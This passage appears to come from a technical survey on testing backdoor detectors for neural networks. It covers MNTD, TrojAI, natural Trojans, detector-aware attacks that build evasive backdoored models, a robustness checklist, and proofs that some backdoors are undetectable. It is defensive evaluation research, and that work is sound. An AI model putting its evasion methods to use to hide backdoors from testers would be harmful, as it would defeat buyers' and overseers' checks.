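MNTD's main tests used 256 backdoored networks for each type of trigger. Even if a detector caught all 256, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/256, or about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 backdoored networks without a miss.

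The limit applies only to backdoors produced in the same way as those in the sample. A perfect result on 256 sticker triggers, or even on 25,600, would not show whether the detector can find a backdoor triggered by a robot's position.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, where samples are often much smaller. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* originally flagged two of six clean models in one test. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. Correcting for how far training had moved each model's weights removed both false alarms. But zero out of six is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 39%. (The rule of three is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

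The two false alarms also show why clean test models should be trained with a variety of recipes. The earlier false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe, and a harmless change to that recipe was enough to produce errors. A supplier is unlikely to use the same recipe as the detector's developers.

### Do researchers report false alarms?

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) focus on proving that no detector can work against every backdoor. They also observe that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences flag clean ones.

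This criticism is a little too strong for model-level detectors, since the tests of AEVA and MNTD described earlier both included clean networks. However, Pichler and colleagues note that most of the literature deals with detecting triggered inputs or removing backdoors already known to exist, and the criticism is more convincing there.

The review by Abad and colleagues supports this with a broader sample. Most of the 183 papers they examined, published from 2018 to 2025, do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. More papers have done so over the years, but the review describes the information as vague.

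Several papers from 2026 improve on this by testing detectors on clean models, though the results are not always reassuring. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) notes late in its evaluation that "every result so far assumes the audited model is backdoored", then applies its detector to 48 clean models and wrongly flags about a quarter of them. At that rate, if 1% of models had backdoors and the detector caught them all, only 4% of its flags would be correct. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also tests an input-level detector on clean models, but with only 50 prompts per setting, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by two percentage points.

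Yu, Fang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, with eight detectors tested on the same 210 clean and 1,200 backdoored image classifiers. All eight need a network's weights or gradients, so the results don't show which output-only detector is best. They do show how much false alarms matter. The last two columns of this table apply the base-rate calculation to some of the results, assuming that 1% of networks have backdoors:

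| Detector | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 45.3% | 13.8% | 3.2% | 0.64% |
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% | 1.8% | 0.78% |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.0% | 1.5% | 0.30% |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 0.95% | 51% | 0.03% |
| DFBScanner, larger test | 97.2% | 4.2% | 19% | 0.03% |

BARBIE has the second-highest detection rate, but a flag from it raises the probability that a network is backdoored only from 1% to 1.5%. Yu, Fang and colleagues think it performed poorly because their clean networks were diverse, each trained from a different random start.

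The false-positive rate of 0.95% in the DFBScanner paper's abstract comes from two false alarms among 210 clean networks. A larger test of 382 clean networks, which included those 210, produced 16 false alarms. The other 172 networks therefore produced 14, a rate of 8%. If the subset was chosen at random, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times, so the two tests may have differed in some other way.

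### Hidden test models in TrojAI

Developers can also make a detector's error rates look better than they are by adjusting it until it does well on the test models. The TrojAI programme tried to prevent this by keeping its test models secret. Reese and colleagues report that the test teams produced 19,264 networks during the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The networks ranged from tiny controllers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

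Each round of the competition covered one kind of task and usually had three sets of networks. Teams received the training set with the correct answers. The test set determined the official results and stayed on a server at NIST, the US standards agency. The holdout set was also secret and was for checking whether teams had adapted their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training, 100 test and 100 holdout networks.

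Teams could submit a detector, as a software package, about once every 12 hours. The server ran each package offline and returned the results. No one could inspect a suspicious network by hand, so the test was closer to automated screening than to an expert investigation. In later rounds the organisers released fewer training networks, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few examples.

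For early rounds, success meant a cross-entropy below about 0.345. A detector that answers 50% for every network scores 0.69.

Reese and colleagues then looked for two kinds of overfitting. They compared results on all three sets in the image round of February 2021 to see whether detectors had memorised their training networks. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set but poorly on the secret test and holdout sets. Its next submission did worse on the training set but better on the secret sets, and beat the round. Results were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they found no sign that teams had learned the test set by trial and error.

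The other check revealed a more serious problem. It ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 networks they were built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some teams improved with experience, and one team's last detectors also did well on the August networks and reasonably on the December ones. Since all three rounds involved image classification, good results on a hidden test set do not guarantee that a detector will work on another supplier's networks, even for the same kind of task.

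A likely reason, according to the programme's later analysis, is that many detectors were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the network's accuracy, the trigger's characteristics and the level of noise, most of which a buyer may not know. These detectors coped better with changes in network design or source data.

### Natural Trojans in clean networks

Some clean networks cause false positives in many detectors. In the first 12 TrojAI rounds, the test teams found that 126 of 1,730 clean test networks (7%) caused false positives in at least half of the competing teams' best detectors. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and at most 3% in the other three.

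Reese and colleagues call these networks candidates for "natural vulnerabilities", or natural Trojans, because ordinary training can teach a network a shortcut that works like a trigger. In their example, a classifier of aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could build a pitch at a military base to make the classifier label the base a school, even though no one had tampered with the network.

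The candidates had often been hardened more strongly against adversarial examples. In a round on the sentiment of written reviews, which used 11 collections of reviews, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many networks with the same settings caused no trouble. Still, a manufacturer that hardens its networks for safety may get more false alarms as a result.

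To find out whether clean networks contain something like a trigger, the test teams optimised small patches on traffic signs to make networks give a wrong label. They did this for both clean and backdoored networks. Some patches on the backdoored networks in effect rediscovered the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on both kinds of network. Of these, none that matched the size and position of real triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

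A tester can use this to follow up when a detector that recovers triggers flags a network. If the recovered patch works on nearly every new image, a planted backdoor is much more likely than a natural weakness. The 80% figure comes from one round of networks that had already been hardened, so it is not a general dividing line. A natural weakness that a patch can exploit 60% of the time would also be a good reason not to use the network in a car.

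Natural Trojans limit how much adding a second detector can help. Combining detectors did improve results in TrojAI's December 2020 round, where a classifier that used the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148. Classifiers restricted to one team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average. But an operator can't multiply two detectors' 4% false-positive rates to get a combined rate of 0.16%, because both may flag the same clean networks with natural Trojans.

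### Weak backdoors

Benchmarks usually include only backdoors that work reliably. TrojAI, for example, discarded networks whose triggers failed too often. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. An unreliable backdoor also needs fewer poisoned training examples, which could make it harder to detect.

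The test teams therefore went back to some of the discarded networks, whose backdoors were weak. In a round on question answering, the original backdoored networks had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the weak networks scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The teams ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the weak networks, and the AUC fell by less than 0.05 for half of the detectors.

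The results for large language models were much less encouraging. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the round's 12 test models, in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers then tested the detectors on 12 backdoored models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The exact scores are uncertain with so few models, but detectors that scored perfectly on strong backdoors clearly did not always detect weaker ones.

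## Constructing models that make a detector fail

Researchers measure a detector's detection rate on backdoored networks that they built for the test. An attacker needs only one network, and will avoid the kinds that the detector catches. To learn how the detector would perform against such an attacker, someone has to study it and try to build a failing example, which is a working backdoored network that the detector passes as clean. *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning* (Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) makes the stronger claim that nobody can understand a defence's limits without one.

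### What a single failure proves

"MNTD detects backdoored image classifiers" is a claim about every such classifier. A thousand correct verdicts support it without proving it, but one working backdoored classifier that passes the test refutes it. A failing example does not refute the narrower claim that "MNTD had an average AUC of 0.97 on networks with these triggers", which is easy to misread as the general one.

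A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a detector catches 99% of sticker backdoors, 97% of blended ones and 20% of backdoors triggered by an echo, and a benchmark contains the three kinds in the proportions 45%, 45% and 10%. The benchmark result is

0.45 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.90

An attacker who knows these three rates will use an echo, so the relevant rate against this attacker is the lowest, 20%.

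An average detection rate can also hide a failure when researchers try several attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which concerns adversarial examples, recommends keeping the best attack for each item instead of averaging over each attack separately. Suppose a researcher builds two versions of each of ten backdoors, and the detector misses only the first version of backdoors 1 to 5 and the second version of backdoors 6 to 10. The detection rate is 50% for each version, but an attacker who can make both versions can get all ten backdoors past the detector.

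Random testing is a poor substitute for this kind of search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an adversary looks for it on purpose. The paper calls robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, and the only evidence for that is serious attempts that failed.

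### Are failing examples realistic?

One objection to building such models is that real attackers don't have the detector's code, many graphics cards and months to spend. Carlini and colleagues similarly concede that people may have little financial reason to attack a self-driving car's sign recognition, the favourite example in this field. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that breaking a defence doesn't show its technique to be worthless. A detector that a specialist can defeat may still stop most attackers.

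How much this matters depends on how many attackers prepare for the detector. In the earlier base-rate example, a pass lowered the risk of a backdoor from 1% to 0.04%. If half the attackers prepare for the detector and always evade it, the overall miss rate is 52% and a pass lowers the risk only to 0.54%. The test still reduces the risk, but by much less than it would at its published error rates.

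There are good reasons to allow for attackers who know how a detector works. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Xu and colleagues have published MNTD's code, so an attacker can run it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker may be the supplier, who already has the skills and computers to train networks. For much the same reason, Berta and colleagues' mystery-shopping experiments included a provider who adapts to the test.

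Another worry is that publishing such models helps attackers. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) faced this worry in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, which had a track for backdoors that are hard to detect. They limited that track to small digit classifiers and argued that if serious undetectable backdoors are possible, defenders are better off knowing.

A model that evades a detector reveals a useful weakness only if its backdoor still works. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes TRACE, which detects individual inputs that contain a trigger. The paper also tests TRACE against an attacker who has full knowledge of it. The attacker's networks sometimes evaded TRACE, but their backdoors became much less effective. This is evidence in TRACE's favour, though slightly weaker for a moving machine, where a trigger that works occasionally may be enough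 to cause harm.

The network must also still perform its ordinary task well, or the buyer will reject it without any detector. The experiment has to state what the attacker knew. If an attacker with a copy of the exact detector can build a network that evades it, then keeping the detector secret matters. Success by an attacker who knew only the general method would be much more alarming.

Carlini and colleagues add that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the conditions the defence was meant for. For example, a backdoored model triggered by a room echo would not refute a detector meant only for sticker triggers. This limit does not protect MNTD, because Xu and colleagues assume an attacker with "maximum capability and arbitrary strategies".

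### The test that MNTD's developers ran

Xu and colleagues attacked MNTD themselves, assuming that the attacker knew everything about it, including the meta-classifier's weights and the ten tuned queries. In all nine combinations of task and trigger from their main experiments, backdoored networks prepared with this knowledge always evaded detection, with a negligible loss of clean accuracy and attack success.

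A tester could keep the weights and queries secret, but they may leak if they never change. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, MNTD-robust, with a secret that the tester can replace. In ordinary MNTD, the tester tunes the meta-classifier and the queries together. In MNTD-robust, the tester gives the meta-classifier random weights, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the queries until the meta-classifier scores backdoored shadow models higher than clean ones.

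A random classifier can work. In a toy version with one query and two classes, the score is a weighted sum of the two outputs. A clean network returns (0.6, 0.4) and a backdoored one returns (0.8, 0.2).

- If the random weights are 0.8 and −0.5, the clean network scores 0.28 and the backdoored one 0.54, which is the right order.
- If the weights are −0.3 and 0.9, the scores are 0.18 and −0.06, which is the wrong order. The tester then has to find a different query, one on which the backdoored network scores higher.

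Each draw of weights thus leads to its own queries. An attacker who doesn't know the draw doesn't know the queries either.

To test MNTD-robust, Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker understood the whole procedure but not the tester's random numbers. The attacker made a separate draw, prepared networks that evaded the resulting detector, and submitted them to the tester's. These are the AUCs:

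| Task | Trigger | Ordinary MNTD, unprepared attacker | MNTD-robust, unprepared attacker | MNTD-robust, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| | Blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| | Blend | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| | Blend | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
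| Electricity use | Patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | Inserted words | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

When nobody is trying to evade the detector, the randomness lowers the detector's score only slightly on average, although the score for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 drops by 0.11. Against networks built to evade it, the detector's AUC stays between 0.76 and 0.97. That is far better than certain failure, but at 0.76 the detector still misranks about one in four pairs of a clean and a backdoored network.

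In all nine rows, MNTD-robust did worse on prepared networks than on unprepared ones. Xu and colleagues write that detection improves under attack in some cases, but this is true only in comparison with ordinary MNTD. Two of the scores in the last column are higher than ordinary MNTD's.

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender can easily replace it, and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. MNTD-robust meets the first because drawing a new secret doesn't require new shadow models. For digits, replacing the secret should take about two minutes if retuning is as fast as training the ordinary meta-classifier.

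The second condition depends on how the tester works. If a model store returns a suspicion score for every upload and never changes its draw, a patient supplier can learn from the scores. If the suspect network runs on the supplier's own server, the supplier also receives the queries. In both cases the tester should make a new draw for every test and report only a verdict.

The 0.89 average was measured against an attacker who prepared for a single random draw of the defence. An attacker who prepared for a range of possible draws might do better, and Carlini and colleagues ask that tests of a randomised defence properly account for the randomness. I would treat 0.89 as an upper estimate of MNTD-robust's performance against prepared attackers.

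### Digits in 2022

Rajabi and colleagues studied this problem in safety-critical cyber-physical systems where users see only a network's outputs, but their experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger, a 4-by-4-pixel square, made the network classify each digit as the next one. This is the all-to-all backdoor that Gu and colleagues built for digits in 2017, although Rajabi and colleagues call it "multi-target" and present it as a new class of attack.

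They prepared one backdoored network with knowledge of the detector (which they call MTND) and compared it with others:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detector was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.3% | – | 100% |
| Backdoored, ordinary | 91.9% | 81.1% | 96.3% |
| Backdoored, intermediate version | 98.7% | 87.4% | 99.4% |
| Backdoored, prepared for the detector | 90.2% | 96.8% | 0% |

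The detector's AUC fell from 0.994 for the ordinary backdoored network to 0.495 for the prepared one. The trigger worked better in the prepared network, so a weaker backdoor does not explain the drop.

The prepared network's weakness is its low accuracy on clean inputs. On 1,000 test digits, it would make about 98 mistakes, compared with about 7 for the clean network. Any buyer who has a labelled test set and knows roughly how accurate digit classifiers can be would reject it.

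The evasion does not explain all of the lost accuracy, since the ordinary backdoored network was almost as inaccurate. Xu and colleagues had trained backdoored digit networks to above 98% accuracy, so starting from a better network might have avoided much of the loss. The intermediate version in the table recovered the accuracy, but the detector still caught it. The experiment therefore shows that a working backdoor can get past this detector, but not whether it can do so in a network accurate enough for a careful buyer to accept.

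The detector was also simpler than MNTD. It seems to have scored the response to each random image separately, whereas MNTD joins the responses to ten tuned queries, which gives a tester more information. The paper doesn't make clear how many networks the percentages represent.

### Four tasks in 2024

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with MNTD itself. The team included Rajabi and two of MNTD's developers, Xu and Li. They used three image tasks and spoken commands, drew triggers in the same way as the original MNTD tests, and again prepared the backdoored networks with knowledge of the detector.

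The AUC was measured in three situations. In the first, the detector never changes. In the second, the defender has retrained the detector on earlier evasive networks, and the attacker then responds. In the third, the defender retrains after the attacker's last response. Before any preparation, MNTD's AUC on these tasks was between 0.94 and 1.00.

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary and prepared (%) | Attack success, prepared (%) | AUC, fixed detector | AUC, attacker moves last | AUC, defender moves last |
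|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Patch | 98.4, 98.3 | 99.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| | Blend | 98.1, 98.1 | 99.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 61.3, 60.1 | >99.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| | Blend | 59.3, 59.0 | 88.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Patch | 48.3, 44.7 | 94.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.78 |
| | Blend | 48.4, 43.1 | 91.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 83.3, 74.8 | 95.2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
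| | Blend | 83.1, 74.1 | 97.0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.75 |

("Ordinary" here means an ordinary backdoored network.)

The digit results avoid the main defect of the 2022 experiment. The prepared networks lost at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so an accuracy check would not have caught them. Their triggers worked more than 99% of the time, and the fixed detector ranked every prepared network as less suspicious than every clean one. The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 was also small.

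On spoken commands, however, the prepared networks lost about nine percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer could detect with a few hundred recordings. But the buyer would need to know that a clean network should get about 83% right. Otherwise, the buyer might think a network that gets 75% right is just mediocre.

Retraining the detector brought the AUC back to between 0.62 and 0.88 on the image tasks. On the audio task, it recovered to 0.75 for blended sounds but reached only 0.28 for patches of sound, so the retrained detector still tended to rank clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Sahabandu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The audio task matters here because voice commands are the closest input in this experiment to what a car or robot might receive.

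These numbers have wide margins of error. AUC is the fraction of clean-backdoored pairs that a detector orders correctly, and all but one of the AUCs in the paper's main table are multiples of 1/1024 after rounding. This suggests that each comparison used 32 clean and 32 backdoored networks, or 1,024 pairs. At that sample size, an AUC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The AUCs of zero are much more reliable, because the detector had to misorder all 1,024 pairs to produce them.

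Sahabandu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse. The AUCs of these three fell to around 0.5 or below in most cases, although Neural Cleanse and TABOR still had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67 on spoken commands. They conclude that the attack works largely regardless of the detector. I find this conclusion too strong. For this test they also switched the prepared networks to all-to-all backdoors, which Neural Cleanse cannot detect anyway, so the drop may have little to do with preparing the networks for a detector.

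*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a three-page conference poster on the same work, describes the research as work in progress and the results as preliminary. Both versions also contain a proof that the outputs of clean and backdoored networks can coincide, which the next section discusses.

### An AUC of 0 and an AUC of 0.5

It is tempting to read an AUC of 0 as the most complete defeat a detector can suffer. In one respect it is the opposite. Suppose three clean networks have suspicion scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and consider two pairs of backdoored ones:

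| Scores of the backdoored networks | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the detector separates the two groups perfectly but has the labels reversed, as TeCo largely did with audio triggers, so reversing the scores would give an AUC of 1. In the second row, the backdoored networks are mixed in with the clean ones, so the ranking contains no information and reversing it still gives an AUC of 0.5.

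Mazeika and colleagues ran into this problem in their competition. They ranked the evasive networks by how much the detectors' AUC dropped, so teams had a reason to push the AUC below 0.5. Someone who reversed the scores of two of the detectors could then have identified those networks more often than by chance.

A tester can flag scores that are unusually low as well as those that are unusually high. Reversing every score instead would miss ordinary backdoored networks, which still score high. If clean networks nearly always score between 0.3 and 0.5, then a score of 0.05 is as abnormal as one of 0.9, and a two-sided rule would catch both the ordinary backdoors and the evasive ones in the first row. The zeros that Sahabandu and colleagues measured against the fixed detector suggest that such a rule might have worked on those networks, at least if the clean scores were close together. It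 would not work for long, since an attacker who knew about it would aim for a score in the clean range.

The distinction also explains how the 2022 results could have a detection rate of 0% but an AUC of 0.495. The detector flagged nothing from the prepared network at the chosen threshold, and an AUC this close to 0.5 means that no other threshold would have been much use, even with the detector's decisions reversed. By AUC, the 2022 network was better hidden than the 2024 networks were from the fixed detector.

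### Who moves last

The three situations in the 2024 experiment differ only in who acted last, and the AUC ranges from about 0 to 0.88 as a result. A claim that a detector withstands or fails against prepared attackers therefore means little without the order in which the two sides acted.

*Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one tailored to a defence after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes anything, the test has to start again. This order fits the sale of a network quite well, because a supplier can read the published paper on a detector before delivering the network. Retraining the detector on known failing examples helps against networks already in circulation, but an attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector. The middle AUC column of the 2024 table shows the results of this further attack.

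Even then, retraining doesn't always help. In the evasive track of the competition that Mazeika and colleagues ran, each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers trained a new MNTD on some of these networks and tested it on the rest. It did no better than chance against the winning entries. The track's two other detectors checked accuracy and how specific each network's response was to its trigger, so a team could not win just by letting accuracy drop. For the three best teams, the highest AUCs among the three detectors were 0.49, 0.53 and 0.54, compared with 0.94 for ordinary backdoored networks.

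The organisers next prepared 1,000 digit networks, backdoored half of them with one of the best evasive methods, and invited teams to detect the backdoored ones. The established detectors failed, with AUCs of 0.50 for MNTD, 0.60 for Neural Cleanse and 0.49 for ABS, another white-box method. The teams' new detectors reached 1.00, 1.00 and 0.997. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still catch a backdoor that evades existing ones.

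The competition's results offer limited reassurance to someone who can see only a network's outputs, because the most successful new detectors worked directly on the weights. The results show that the evasive networks still carried traces of the backdoor, but not that those traces reached the outputs.

A machine's owner can act last by retesting the network with a better detector months after it first passed, provided that the owner can still query it. Saved outputs from the first test aren't enough, because a new detector will usually need new queries. But each software update gives the supplier another chance to respond.

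### Judging a claim of robustness

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for defences against adversarial examples. They warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the best defences do not. The following questions adapt the checklist to backdoor detectors, and the same warning applies.

1. What exactly is the claim? It should name the tasks, the kinds of backdoor, the outputs the tester receives, and what the attacker knows. If part of the detector is secret, ask how often the tester replaces it and whether a supplier could work it out from the queries or the verdicts.

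2. Did anyone attack the finished detector? *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, notes that many academic evaluations use attackers who do not adapt. A test of that kind is a baseline. If the developers changed the detector after the attack, they need a new attack.

3. Did the backdoors still work? *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a useful example, a detector for models that combine images and text. Its developers trained 75 backdoored models at each of several strengths of evasion. The triggers still worked in more than 97.5% of cases throughout, and at one of these strengths the detector caught 97.5% of the models. The same result with broken triggers would have meant very little.

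4. Would the buyer have accepted the network? Compare its accuracy with that of a clean network trained for the same task, class by class if possible. A comparison with another backdoored network can hide a loss that both share.

5. How hard did the attacker try? Several different attacks are worth more than many variants of one. It also helps to see detection plotted against attack success. An attacker who gives up the backdoor entirely is left with a clean network, which the detector should pass, so detection has to fall somewhere along the way. If it never does, the attack was probably faulty.

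6. How large was the effect? Yu and colleagues trained 240 backdoored networks for each of two detector-aware attacks on DFBScanner and write that both bypass it "to some extent". A buyer needs the miss rate at the threshold in use, the false-alarm rate on clean networks at that same threshold, and the number of networks behind each.

7. Is the AUC below 0.5? Then reverse the scores before calling the backdoor undetectable.

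8. Who moved last, and what happened when the other side replied?

9. Can outsiders repeat the test? Developers naturally want their own attack to fail, and Carlini and colleagues advise them to switch sides and try as hard as they can to break their own defence. They also ask for the code and the trained models. When one group re-examined a set of published defences in 2018, its members spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

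## What no output-only test can guarantee

When an example exposes a weakness in one detector, its developers can often fix it, but four mathematical limits apply to every detector that meets their assumptions. Those assumptions need as much attention as the limits, since some describe attackers or networks that a tester is unlikely to encounter.

### Too many triggers to try

Suppose the trigger is a 4-by-4-pixel patch at a known place in a greyscale image. Each of the 16 pixels has one of 256 brightness values, so there are 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible patches. If the network reacts to exactly one of them, a tester who had tried a billion random patches every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding it.

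If each query has a probability ε of containing the trigger, m queries find it with probability at most mε. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that this bound also holds for a tester who chooses each query after studying the earlier answers. The proof assumes that the trigger is random and that the network behaves exactly like a clean one on every input without the trigger. Until a query contains the trigger, the answers match a clean network's, so they don't help the tester choose the next query.

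Srivastava also considers a tester who picks inputs at random from ordinary test data. Suppose snow appears in one test image in 1,000, and the buyer of a self-driving car always drives in snow. A sample of 100 images has a 90% chance of containing no snow. If the car is equally likely to handle snow perfectly or always fail in it, any estimate of its failure rate in snow will be off by at least 23 percentage points on average. The tester can fix this by testing in snow, but can't test for a backdoor the same way without knowing its trigger.

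A trigger random enough to evade any choice of test queries will, on average, be just as rare in ordinary use as in testing. It becomes dangerous when someone who knows the trigger presents it to the machine.

The counting argument assumes that only an exact copy of the trigger activates the backdoor, but networks that learn a backdoor from poisoned examples usually react to near matches too. The yellow Post-it in the BadNets photograph worked even though a camera could hardly have reproduced the training sticker pixel for pixel. If the 4-by-4 patch works whenever each pixel is on the correct side of mid-grey, there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 versions, and a tester can try them all. A tester who receives scores may need far fewer queries, because the score for the attacker's class often rises as a guess gets closer to the trigger. B3D and similar searches depend on this. The counting argument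 therefore applies in full only if the attacker has made the backdoor require an exact match.

### How much the outputs overlap

A tester can also detect a backdoor without hitting its trigger, if it has side effects on other outputs. Success then depends on how much the outputs of backdoored models differ from those of clean ones. Suppose a tester sends the same queries to many models and sorts their responses into three groups:

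| Response | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 30% |

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two columns for any response or set of responses. Here it is 0.1, the difference for "high".

Every detector flags some set of responses, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models,

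accuracy = ½ + ½ × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) ≤ ½ + TV/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%, against 50% for guessing. A detector that flags "high" reaches this limit.

The same inequality gives a lower bound on TV from a detector's accuracy. Berta and colleagues tested 14 clean and 14 backdoored models and classified 26 of the 28 correctly. An accuracy of 93% requires a TV of at least 0.86, so the outputs of the clean and backdoored models must have overlapped very little, although 28 models give only a rough figure.

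TV depends on the queries. Two groups of models that look alike on random noise may differ clearly on other inputs, which is why MNTD tunes its queries. More queries can also help. If each of ten queries has a TV of 0.1 and the answers are independent, Srivastava's formula limits the combined TV to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so accuracy is at most 83%. Answers from a single network usually aren't independent, so the real limit may be higher or lower.

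### Can an attacker remove the difference?

Sahabandu and colleagues analyse an idealised contest in which the defender trains a detector to separate the outputs of clean and backdoored models, the attacker retrains the backdoored model to fool it, and the two continue until neither can improve. They prove that the two output distributions are then identical, so the TV is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing.

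The proof starts with the defender. Let q_C(z) and q_T(z) be the probabilities that a clean and a backdoored model produce the output z. The best detector gives z the score

h(z) = q_C(z) / (q_C(z) + q_T(z))

which is high for outputs typical of clean models. An output three times as likely to come from a clean model as from a backdoored one scores 0.75. The attacker then benefits from producing such outputs more often. When the detector plays its best response, the attacker's remaining penalty measures how far q_T and q_C are from their average, and it reaches its minimum when the two are equal. Every output then scores 0.5.

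This argument leaves out several features of real tests:

- It lets the detector be any function at all and assumes that both sides reach the exact optimum. In the experiments, both were networks of limited size, and training stopped after 20 rounds.
- It treats the attacker's goals as separate. The proof minimises the difference in outputs without asking whether this makes the network less accurate or the trigger less reliable, although the same weights determine all three. The evasive networks for spoken commands did lose accuracy.
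- Its queries are random noise from a fixed distribution. Two models can respond alike to noise and differently to photographs or sensor readings.
- One clean and one backdoored model stand for all the models that a tester might meet.

The proof has a further gap because its detector receives an output but not the query that produced it. Suppose one network outputs "stop" for the first query and "speed limit" for the second, and another does the reverse. Both produce each label half the time, so their output distributions are identical, yet a tester who knows the order of the queries can tell them apart. MNTD keeps this information because it concatenates its outputs for ten queries in a fixed order. The proposition would cover MNTD only if it treated all ten together as a single output and the attacker matched their joint distribution.

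The proposition therefore explains why an attacker can make progress against a detector, but it doesn't prove that a working backdoor can escape every output-only test. The experiments didn't reach the predicted end point, because retraining usually restored much of the detector's AUC.

### A guarantee based on cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves a much stronger result, which holds even if the tester can choose any queries. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, without the bank noticing. Earlier work often called backdoors undetectable because they evaded the detectors available at the time, but it did not formally define the term.

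Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if, for every efficient tester T who can query the model but not look inside it,

|Pr(T flags a backdoored model) − Pr(T flags a clean model)| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The right-hand side, negl(n), is a negligible function, which means it eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The left-hand side is the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so with equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, an efficient tester's accuracy is at most ½ + negl(n)/2.

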